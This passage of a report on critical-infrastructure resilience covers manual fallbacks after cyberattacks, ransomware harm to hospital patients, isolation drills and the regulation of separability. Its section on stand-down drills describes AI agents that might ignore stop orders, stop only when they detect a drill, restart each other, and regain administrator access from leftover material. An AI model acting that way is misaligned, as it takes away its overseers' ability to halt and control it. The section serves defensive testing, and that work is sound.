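The best-known success of a manual fallback followed a cyberattack in western Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen logins to take remote command of control systems at three regional electricity companies and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, an American security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

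The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair. They wiped computers, ruined the devices that passed commands to substations, and scheduled backup power to shut off for some of the companies' servers. Thousands of fake calls kept customers from reaching one company's call centre. The companies couldn't simply reconnect their computers and close the breakers from the control room.

Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that switching to manual operation disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid, so the fallback also cut the intruder off from the power supply.

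ICS-CERT reported that the companies were still working under constraints two months later. The US team relied on interviews because it couldn't examine the technical evidence itself, but SANS and E-ISAC also had malware samples and some logs, and they rated the cause as confirmed. They considered the outage small on a national scale. A longer or wider one would have needed many more crews. The investigators advise companies to count their spare control devices and to be able to run the grid in separate islands if they can't replace every device quickly.

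Another supplier can sometimes serve as the fallback. News emerged in August 2026 that a small British power plant had been shut for four days after an attack attributed to Iranian hackers. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* reports that the wider energy system was never at risk. The government has not said whether the attackers reached the plant's controls or staff disconnected it as a precaution.

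### Norsk Hydro, the Irish health service and Synnovis

Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, in March 2019. The BBC reported that it affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites and cost the company about £45 million. Staff turned to pen and paper, and some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. A week after the attack, Hydro said most of its division for shaped aluminium products was producing at 70–80% of normal, but the building systems unit was almost at a standstill.

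Hydro's smelters kept running with more manual work. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas a factory that makes parts to order needs each customer's measurements. That probably explains some of the difference and suggests that made-to-order factories should print the next few weeks' orders as well as their machine settings.

The Irish health service shut down all its computer systems on 14 May 2021, after ransomware had begun encrypting them. PwC's review for the service's board found that the attackers had first got in eight weeks earlier. The attackers handed over a decryption key on 20 May, but staff didn't finish decrypting the servers until 21 September, 130 days after the shutdown. Many systems returned sooner, but decrypting all the servers took longer than the three months that CI Fortify asks operators to plan for.

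In June 2024, attackers disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England reported that the two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death to the attack.

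As part of their fallback, the London hospitals gave more type O blood, which is safe for most people, because they couldn't match patients' blood types as quickly as usual. This used up shared stock, and the national blood service had to appeal for type O donors within a week. A fallback that draws on a national reserve may work for one group of hospitals and fail if attackers hit several groups at once.

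### What happens to patients when hospital computers stop

Some of the strongest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to the records of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. An earlier draft, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The published study therefore compares hospitals under attack with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

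The number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld (2024), reporting on an earlier draft, described a rise from about three deaths per 100 admitted patients to four. That draft put the additional deaths at 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

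The usual fallback of sending ambulances elsewhere could not help those patients. The figures also matter to a defender considering shutting down a hospital's systems to remove an intruder, because losing a drug chart puts a patient in similar danger whoever caused the loss. But the averages combine hospitals with and without good paper procedures, so they can't show how many deaths better preparation would have prevented.

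Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the evidence on how this affected survival there is mixed. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at these hospitals, but Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one in which cardiac arrest survival fell from 40% to 4.5%. That study covered few patients (one survivor in 22 gives 4.5%). A few minutes' delay matters far more in a cardiac arrest than in most admissions, so an average over all patients could easily miss such an effect.

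*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 had a higher mortality index that year. This is weak evidence about the attack's effect, because the index covers the whole year and the worst disruption lasted about a week. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised mortality.

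The review by Straw and colleagues collected 316 reported harms, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from posts on Reddit. The studies measured outcomes too differently to combine, and a collection of reports can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. The review is more useful as a list of problems a fallback should cover. Some hospitals lost telephones and pagers along with their records. The Reddit posts described electronic doors that kept staff from reaching patients, and ward alarms that failed. A hospital with plenty of paper forms may therefore also need someone with keys to its doors.

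### Losing the skill to work without the machine

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with leaving people in reserve. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then expect the same operator to take over when the machine fails. By then the operator has had little practice. The takeover also tends to come when something unusual is happening, so it demands more skill than routine operation.

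Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, training them on a simulator. She argued that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators almost never get to intervene.

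Aviation has the same problem. *A Rubicon*, Geer's 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, cites reports that pilots' manual skills decline once they fly mostly on automation. One researcher quoted in the essay thought the loss was particularly acute among senior long-haul pilots.

In a more recent study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

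The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study can't prove it, because it didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were also still switching between working with AI and without it, so the results don't show what would happen if the AI suddenly shut down after years of constant use, or how quickly the skill would return.

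To maintain a manual fallback, it is sensible to have people regularly do the work by hand, although this takes time and reduces efficiency. CISA recommends drills as well as written plans, according to Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

### Whether society should preserve non-digital alternatives

Geer argues that leaving these decisions to individual companies will produce too few fallbacks. He reasons that if a bank depends on a phone company that depends on a power company, the bank bears the risks of all three, and nobody can add up all such links across a society. People therefore underestimate the risk. Each quiet year makes them feel safer, so they come to depend on the systems even more.

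Spare copies of a digital system help when parts wear out at random, but an intruder who can break one copy can usually break an identical one. Geer concludes that a society needs alternatives that work by a different mechanism, which older manual methods usually do. He calls for a "continuously exercised analog option", meaning one that people use regularly. He gives cash as an example, since a shop that accepts it can still sell food when card payments fail. *Giving Up On Cybersecurity*, in the UCLA Law Review, makes a similar case for "low-tech redundancy", such as knowing how to navigate without turn-by-turn directions.

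Geer argues for keeping manual equipment while it still exists, because it is already paid for and keeping it costs little compared with recreating it later. He thinks rebuilding a non-digital world from nothing would be unaffordable. Countries that moved straight to digital systems never had this fallback, and older industrial countries will lose it if they let the equipment deteriorate.

His argument is strongest for equipment like breakers and valves, as the Ukrainian crews showed. But he understates how much manual methods depend on the same resources. They all need people, and an epidemic or a war could leave the hospital, the power company and the waterworks short of staff at the same time. Many also need fuel and roads.

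Some services also have no workable manual form. Nobody can aim a modern radiotherapy machine by hand, for example, and some of the cancer patients in Straw and colleagues' review were harmed because an attack had disabled these machines. When the Irish attack halted radiotherapy at public hospitals, the health service arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients.

Cases like these limit Geer's remedy, but his point about different mechanisms still applies. The alternative could be an independent digital system, such as radiotherapy machines at another hospital that use a different manufacturer's software and a different login service. For other services, a very poor manual version may be enough. A hospital that can do only 50 blood tests a day by hand can't run a normal clinic, but it may be able to keep its intensive care ward open.

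## Testing whether the separation works

An operator can install isolation points and write manual procedures without knowing whether they will work together. Passing an audit is weak evidence that they will. Honeywell surveyed 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure in 2026. Of the organisations that had passed every compliance audit, 74% reported a significant incident, compared with 73% of those with failures or findings, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Audits may still prevent some harm, but an operator has to disconnect a service and see what stops to find out whether it survives isolation.

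### A plan in five stages

The last of the six steps in the joint advice is to create and test an isolation plan. The Australian Signals Directorate's example is a fictional electricity transmission company that cuts its connections in five stages. The last two columns here illustrate what the company might lose and when it might act.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What it might lose | Possible trigger |
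|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to operational technology (OT) | Repairs from home | A government warning of attacks on electricity companies |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Repairs from the office | A break-in at one of its suppliers |
| 3 | All connections between OT and other systems | Automatic reports and billing data | An intruder on the office network |
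| 4 | Less important connections to other companies' OT | Some data from neighbouring grids | An intruder at a neighbouring company |
| 5 | Everything else that connects to the vital systems | Automatic exchange with the grid operator | Signs of tampering in the OT |

The early stages do little collateral harm, so the company can use them on weak evidence. Suppose the threat would do 100 units of harm. If stage 1 does 1 unit of collateral harm and has a 25% chance of stopping the attack, it is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. If stage 5 does 40 units and has a 90% chance of stopping the attack, the threshold is about 44%. The Directorate insists that operators be able to complete the last stage even if they expect to stop earlier.

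It also calls for linking the triggers to the company's incident response plan. A trigger such as "the threat has become serious" leaves the duty manager to debate what counts as serious. "An administrator account that nobody recognises" is easier to act on, and a drill can measure how long the manager takes to act.

The Directorate tells operators to keep a secure paper copy of the plan, since an intruder could delete the digital one.

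After the cut, staff have to check that it worked. Each router's routing table lists where to send traffic for each range of addresses. If a router in the plant still lists a route to the office, a connection may remain open or reopen when somebody plugs a cable back in. Such entries are easier to spot if all the plant's addresses fall in one range. The Directorate also recommends monitoring traffic and having software regularly try to connect between the plant and the office in both directions. These checks should continue throughout the isolation, because a technician might connect a modem on the twelfth day to get a manual from a supplier.

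### Why one system at a time isn't enough

The Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only some of them may miss dependencies. Suppose a water company has two treatment works, North and South, which both set their clocks from a server in the office. If either works can't reach that server, it gets the time from the other works. The company isolates North for a weekend, and North gets the correct time from South, which is still connected to the office. A month later South passes the same test by getting the time from North. In a real attack the company isolates both, and neither has a reliable clock.

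A company with ten vital systems could isolate 1,023 different combinations of them. It doesn't have to try them all, because isolating all ten together is the hardest test for a given length of time, since none can rely on a system that is still connected. A weekend may still be too short for the clocks to drift far enough to cause trouble, so staff should also check where each computer gets its time.

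Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, warned in September against relying on "short, isolated little tests", according to MeriTalk. He also said operators can start small, for example by testing whether employees can communicate by backup methods. Small tests let operators find the obvious faults before they attempt a larger test.

### What to measure

A drill is more useful if the company sets targets beforehand. These are invented results from a three-day drill at the water company:

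| Measure | How to count it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to isolate | From the trigger to the last check that no route is open | 30 minutes | 190 minutes |
| Service level held | Lowest delivery on any day | 15 million litres | 16 million litres |
| Days sustained | Until the first supply, certificate or staff rota runs out | 90 days | 20 days (projected) |
| Unexpected failures | Anything that stopped and wasn't on the list | 0 | 4 |
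| Time to reconnect safely | From the order to reconnect until every link passes its checks | 2 days | 5 days |

If staff spent 150 of the 190 minutes looking for a manager who could approve the cut, the company needs to give someone on each shift that authority. Faster switches would save little time. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 15% said they contained incidents in minutes through automation, up from 10% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). These figures come from another vendor and call for caution, but even if they are accurate, most operators would have been too slow to contain NotPetya, which infected Maersk in seven minutes.

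Staff have to project the number of days sustained, because few companies will isolate themselves for three months to test it. They can measure how much fuel and chlorine they use in the drill, then look up when each certificate and software licence expires. They can also copy the control server onto a spare machine with no outside connections and set its clock forward 90 days. In the earlier example, this would have shown that the server's 30-day certificate could not renew itself.

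Before reconnecting isolated systems, staff have to install the security patches those systems missed and scan them for malware. If isolation keeps doing the same harm each day until the systems are reconnected, three days of isolation followed by five days of reconnecting does eight days' worth of harm. Slow reconnection therefore makes managers more reluctant to isolate systems at all.

No unexpected failures would be a good result on the tenth drill. On the first, it may mean that nobody looked closely.

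### What a run of faultless drills proves

Suppose a company runs one drill a month for a year, and all 12 succeed. If each drill fails independently with probability p, the chance of 12 successes is (1 − p)¹². The highest failure rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

At 95% confidence, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The true rate may be much lower, but the drills can't establish that.

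| Faultless drills | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Counting each switch separately doesn't help. If every drill uses 40 similar switches, 12 drills give 480 successes, which limits the failure rate of one switch to at most about 0.62%. But isolation needs all 40 to work, and the chance that at least one fails is again up to 22%.

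The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and the system stays the same. The company learns little about a Friday night from twelve drills held on Sunday mornings with the most experienced crew. If engineers replace the main firewall after the eighth drill, only the last four test the new one, and the limit rises to 53%. The formula also does not account for repairs. A failed drill that leads staff to a hidden dependency may improve the system more than several successful ones.

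None of this covers an opponent who adapts. A failure rate describes accidents, but an intruder who has read the isolation plan can look for a route it leaves open. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a war game about a Taiwan crisis in which the attacker was an adaptive AI agent. Each choice the defenders made revealed their priorities, and the attacker moved to dependencies they had protected less well. Its targets included vendor connections, software keys and the procedures people use to approve actions.

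A game can't show how well such an attacker would do against a real company. But a company could use the same idea in a harder drill. It would give a red team (people hired to act as attackers) a foothold in the network and a copy of the plan, and ask them to keep their access after the cut. If they failed, the company would know that this team couldn't keep its access in the time allowed.

### Confident security chiefs and uncertain engineers

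SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), presented on 10 November, surveyed people who work with industrial systems. Of 696 respondents, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

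SANS also asked a smaller group of security chiefs what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office computers. Everyone who answered expected operations to continue without a reduction in service. 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated plant systems, and 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls.

The two groups answered different questions, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. If a plant loses its office computers but keeps its central control system, nobody has to run the plant by hand. "Temporarily" could also mean less than 48 hours. But the 62% are relying on manual operation, and many of the people who would have to do it don't know how long they could keep it up.

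The leaders' testing doesn't justify their confidence. Only 14% reported routine technical tests, while 43% described this work as ad hoc or missing major elements. Office security staff had to attend exercises in 83% of cases, but the people who would run the plant (its managers and frontline engineers and operators) had to attend in only 58%. In the previous year's survey, organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). Readiness was also self-reported, and the link may exist because well-run companies do more of everything.

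Only 29% of the organisations in the 2026 survey test their resilience plans at least once a year. Of those that do and have also fully included industrial systems in their recovery planning, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are estimates, and a real recovery might take much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that the longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year. SANS recommends annual tests with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

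A drill should also include a day without the most experienced people. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at serious risk. If those employees attend every drill, the company never finds out what only they know.

### Outside assessments and planned exercises

An outside assessor is less likely to accept a company's assumptions than its own managers are. CISA's pilot assessments focus on organisations that support national security, defence, public health and safety, and the economy, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. The agency will adapt the assessments to each sector. It has not named the participants.

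CISA plans to turn what it learns into guidance on recovery. MeriTalk reported that on 13 October CISA's acting director said the agency was also about to launch a programme of tabletop exercises for operators, but gave no date. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. This can reveal that two managers each thought the other could authorise a cut, but not that a certificate renews through the wrong server.

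### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

The most realistic exercises took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to test tools for restarting a power grid during a cyberattack. Most large generators need outside electricity to start. After a total blackout, engineers therefore perform a black start, in which they begin with a small generator that can start alone and use it to power up the next part of the grid.

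DARPA and its partners built a working grid on the island and cut it off from the mainland's. Sobczak (2018) reported in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* that they ran a week-long exercise there in November 2018 on live 13.2-kilovolt lines. Staff from real electricity companies ran two fictional ones, which had supposedly been without power for a month. They had to keep one derelict building supplied no matter what. Fans kept figures on its roof inflated, so the figures collapsed if the power failed. The island's working animal-disease laboratory stayed on a separate grid.

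One team first restored power by sending people to flip switches by hand, as the Ukrainian crews had done. According to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, the organisers then released data-wiping malware, which forced participants to rebuild much of the network's configuration. The teams synchronised the two companies' grids but struggled to keep them stable. Some researchers mistook normal grid activity for an attack. Newman (2018) reported in Wired that another attack near the end of the week tripped the breakers in all seven substations, forcing the teams to start again from nothing.

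DARPA ran seven exercises, the last in October 2020. In that one, electricity company volunteers and the National Guard operated the tools, instead of the researchers who had built them doing so. In the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, Tim Yardley, who led work on the test grid, says the exercises showed that some of the tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) concludes that the tools can detect threats on a grid, but lists remaining problems, such as the difficulty of examining an infected device to find out what it is doing.

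The Plum Island grid was separate, so the organisers could black it out without harming anyone. The exercise could show whether trained people and good tools can restart a grid under attack. But an electricity company's network has undocumented connections that a purpose-built grid doesn't, so each company still has to test its own network to find hidden dependencies.

### Stand-down drills for AI agents

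Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar test for AI agents, called a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any systems. It has to test them as a team, because OpenAI's agents in July did things together that tests of single agents could have missed.

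An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If the model replies that it has stopped but the harness is still running the model's commands, the agent hasn't stopped. An agent that can detect a drill might also stop during drills but not in an emergency. The organisation should therefore test whether it can cut off agents that don't stop when told to, by revoking their keys, closing their open sessions and stopping the programs they have started.

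If a company has 20 agents and each stops on time in 99% of drills, all 20 will stop in only about 82% of drills, assuming they fail independently. An agent that keeps running may be able to restart the others. After a drill, staff should also start a fresh group of agents and check whether it finds anything the first group left behind, since OpenAI's later agents used such material to regain administrator access.

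These drills matter most where agents can change physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) describes a SANS survey on AI threats in which 26% of the AI systems operating at industrial sites could write data or commands to control systems, and operators of another 26% weren't sure whether theirs could. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey, sponsored by two security vendors, in which only 7.6% of respondents had tested their controls against AI manipulation and were very confident in them as a result.

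Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations give agents no access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. No practical number of drills can provide that certainty. Organisations could more realistically let agents read data first and change settings only after repeated drills, with independent limits on what they can change.

### When the test itself causes an outage

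In an isolation drill, an electricity company disconnects computers while keeping its power lines on. Customers lose power only if the company has overlooked some way the lines depend on those computers. The drill is meant to find such dependencies, so managers have reason to worry that it will cause an outage.

Suppose a hidden fault would cause an outage that does T units of harm if the drill reveals it, and E units if it first appears during a real attack. Let a be the chance that the company will have to isolate its systems before it finds the fault some other way. The expected harm from leaving the fault in place is aE, so the drill is worthwhile when a > T/E. If T is 2 and E is 100, the drill is worthwhile when the chance of a real isolation is above 2%.

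The drill also costs staff time whether or not there is a fault. If that cost is K and the chance of a fault is q, the condition becomes

a > (T + K/q)/E.

With K = 0.5 and q = 25%, the threshold is 4%. Managers who think the chance of a fault is only 5% would put the threshold at 12%, so they see less reason to run the drill that might correct their overconfidence.

The company can reduce T by choosing when and how to test. If full tanks can supply the district for six hours and staff can restore the connections in ten minutes, the pumps can stop during a drill without any customer losing water. Staff should first practise reconnecting a single link, because the drill becomes dangerous if they can't restore the connections. They also need a rule for when to end the drill, such as when the tanks fall to half, and people at the stations who can run the pumps by hand.

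Hospitals have less room for error, because a patient can die during a short outage. A hospital can first have nurses keep paper records while the computers are still on, then disconnect one quiet ward with extra staff present. It may never be able to justify disconnecting intensive care for a drill. It would then have to test that ward with copied systems and simulated patients, which could miss some dependencies that a full test would find.

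## Paying for separability and keeping it intact between crises

A company can pass an isolation drill in March and fail the same drill in September because somebody connected a new service to the plant in between. Isolation points, spare equipment and trained staff cost money every year, and in most years nobody needs them. Managers may therefore refuse to pay for separability, or pay for it once and then fail to maintain it.

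### Why companies spend too little

Shared systems are usually cheaper. A water company that runs its office and plant on one network buys one set of switches and trains one team. Separation and manual fallbacks add equipment and staff that the company must pay for every year. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* quotes Richard Forno, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, as saying of CI Fortify that "companies are, in many cases, not going to spend the money".

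Much of the benefit also goes to other people. If the pumps stop for a week, the company loses a week's revenue, but the district loses its water, and its restaurants, schools and hospital may have to close. Most of the 5,000 organisations hurt by the attack on Jaguar Land Rover had no say in how the carmaker built its network. The British government then guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to support the company's supply chain. This protected suppliers, but a company that expects similar help has less reason to spend its own money on preparation.

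Each new connection is useful on its own. A remote login saves the pump engineer a two-hour drive, and a hosted AI service may spot leaks that staff would miss. The manager who approves the connection can see these benefits, but can't see until a crisis that the plant has become harder to isolate. Once a plant has one connection that nobody can cut, a second does little extra harm, so people have even less reason to refuse it.

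AI adds to this pressure. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five reported having a mature way to govern them.

Jackson argues that resilience could be a competitive advantage. If AI accidents become common, a company or country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could overtake an earlier adopter. This gives companies a selfish reason to prepare, but only for losses they bear themselves. The water company's incentives go wrong because of who benefits and who pays, a question Jackson deliberately leaves out.

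### How fast separation decays

Suppose that each month 2% of a company's sound isolation points gain a bypass, such as a modem or a forgotten cable, and nobody removes any. After three years the share still sound is

0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

If inspectors visit regularly and remove every bypass, the share of sound points falls only until the next visit. The last column assumes that the company has 20 isolation points, that bypasses appear independently, and that isolation works only if all 20 are sound.

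| Inspections | Sound points at the worst moment | Chance that all 20 are sound at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| None for three years | 48% | Less than 1 in a million |
| Every year | 78% | 0.8% |
| Every three months | 94% | 30% |
| Every month | 98% | 67% |

Yearly inspections keep most of the isolation points sound but almost never all of them. If the company had fewer points, all of them would be more likely to be sound at once. With five points and monthly inspections, all five would be sound at least 90% of the time.

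If inspectors never notice a kind of bypass that makes up a tenth of the total, about 7% of the points will have a bypass of that kind after three years, however often the inspectors visit. An occasional drill, or a red team with different methods, may find these bypasses.

Preventing a bypass is cheaper. The company could give every new connection an owner and an expiry date, after which staff disconnect it unless the owner asks to keep it. It could also require anyone who adds a connection to show how the plant would run without it.

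### Comparing upkeep with the losses it prevents

Suppose a water company can maintain its separation for $400,000 a year, and has a 2% chance of needing to isolate itself in any given year. Without a well-maintained system, an attack would cost the district $60 million, of which the company would bear $10 million. The system would prevent these losses three times out of four.

| | Whole district | Company alone |
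|---|---|---|
| Loss from an attack without isolation | $60 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss avoided each year | $900,000 | $150,000 |
| Upkeep each year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly chance of attack at which upkeep pays | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The upkeep is worthwhile for the district but not for the company. A grant of $250,000 a year would make it worthwhile for both, and so would a rule that made the company pay for more of the harm.

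The company can read most of the upkeep cost from its invoices, but the other inputs are much less certain. If the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5% instead of 2%, the expected saving falls to $225,000, and the upkeep is no longer worthwhile even for the district. Nobody can estimate that chance well, because it depends on whether there is a war and which targets the enemy chooses. The three-in-four success rate is also mostly a guess, since the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22% even after a year of faultless monthly drills. The $60 million would be too low if attackers hit the neighbouring companies at the same time and nobody could lend water tankers.

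### Voluntary guidance and public money

CI Fortify is voluntary and doesn't say who should pay. Such guidance still tells willing operators what to do, and regulators can later copy it into rules. The law firm Crowell expects CI Fortify to be hard to ignore after an incident, because regulators, insurers and courts may treat it as the standard a company should have met.

Public money can help operators who are willing to make their systems separable but can't afford to. In March 2026, New York adopted security rules for drinking water and wastewater systems, along with $2.5 million in grants. If each upgrade cost $100,000, the grants would cover 25 utilities. ComplexDiscovery notes that such programmes are large enough to fund individual upgrades but not to redesign a whole sector. A utility may also use a one-off grant to buy a firewall and then be unable to afford staff to maintain it.

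Binding rules for small utilities have met strong resistance in the United States. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it in October.

### Security rules for the American grid

Large power companies have had mandatory rules for much longer. NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability, writes security standards that federal regulators approve and can enforce with fines. Some of the requirements directly concern separability. For example, companies must be able to cut off a vendor's active remote session. For the most important control systems, they must also check for unapproved changes to settings at least every 35 days, which is close to the monthly inspections in the decay example.

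Early versions of NERC's cybersecurity standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, complained that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified even one. NERC later set fixed criteria instead. A rule about vital systems could fail in the same way if it let operators shorten their own lists to save money.

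Compliance paperwork takes about 2.4 million hours a year, according to OMB.report's *Information Collection Request*, which is equivalent to 1,200 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each. Of this, 136,000 hours come from a new requirement to monitor traffic inside protected networks. The federal energy regulator approved a broader version in August 2026, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) by Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring. The requirement is meant to detect intruders who have passed the outer defences, but it could also reveal unapproved connections.

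Regulators do fine companies that break the rules. In 2019 NERC fined one utility, which E&E News identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations. It is harder to tell whether the rules prevent blackouts, because few attackers have seriously tried to cause one in the United States. The standards also mostly exclude local distribution networks, the kind that attackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015.

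### The European Union's NIS2 directive

NIS2 is a European law that sets minimum security standards in 18 sectors, including energy, hospitals and transport. Member states had until October 2024 to turn it into national law, but by January 2025 only six of the 27 had done so, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court and asked for daily fines. States rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law before the judges rule.

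The Dutch law took effect on 15 August and covers about 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Ireland's cabinet has approved publication of a bill, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026). In France, the lower house approved a bill on 17 November, but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text. According to Alliancy's *NIS 2 : l’Assemblée adopte enfin la loi qui impose la cybersécurité*, the French cyber-security agency wants all 18,000 affected organisations to comply by the end of 2028, which is more than four years after the European deadline.

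A related directive on the physical and organisational resilience of essential services has had similar trouble. The Commission took seven countries to court over it in April, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*.

NIS2 requires operators to plan for business continuity and supplier security, but not to be able to run in isolation for months. The French bill goes slightly further towards separability. According to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026), it directs organisations to consider whether they are locked in to a supplier and whether they could stop using critical software. The largest fines for essential organisations would be €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

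Rules like these do lead organisations to spend money on security. Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025), in *NIS Investments 2025*, surveyed 1,080 professionals for the EU's cyber-security agency, and 70% named compliance as the main reason for their organisation's spending. Asked what the spending had achieved, 45% reported better compliance, 41% better risk management, and only 26% better response and recovery.

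The figures on patching are less encouraging. In the agency's 2022 survey, 56% of organisations took more than a month to fix critical flaws. In the latest one, 63% took a month or longer. The two surveys had different respondents, and NIS2 had hardly begun to apply in many countries, so these figures don't show that the law has failed. But the money hadn't led to faster patching by the time of the latest survey.

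Half the respondents named patching as one of the hardest requirements, and nearly as many named business continuity. Old equipment was the most common main obstacle, and more security spending won't remove it unless the money goes toward replacing that equipment. Small companies were further behind, with 63% reporting no security assessment in the previous year.

Banking was the only sector that felt adequately prepared for an attack through a supplier. Philippou and colleagues attribute this to the stricter supplier rules that banks must follow. Banks also have more money than waterworks, which may explain part of the difference, and a bank can feel prepared without ever having disconnected a supplier and kept working.

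### Procurement, liability and insurance

A large customer can demand separability in its contracts without waiting for a new law. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI service unless the hospital can run without it for a month, and a government could rent computing only in data halls that staff can shut off separately. But someone has to check that these requirements are met. The US Defense Department required contractors to protect sensitive data, but its inspector general reported in 2019 that they were not doing so consistently. In November 2025 the department began adding certification requirements to its contracts.

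Liability could make a company pay for harm to others. The main difficulty is that courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A parts supplier that loses orders because an attack has shut down its customer may have nobody to sue. A small operator may also go bankrupt before paying for even a tenth of the damage.

Insurers could charge less to companies that pass isolation drills, but they try to avoid covering the largest losses, which would fall on many customers at once. After NotPetya, the drug maker Merck had to sue its insurers for about $1.4 billion because they argued that the attack was an act of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and later settled. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain severe state-backed attacks. Insurers have little reason to lower premiums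 for customers who prepare for attacks that their policies exclude.

### The year 2000 repairs

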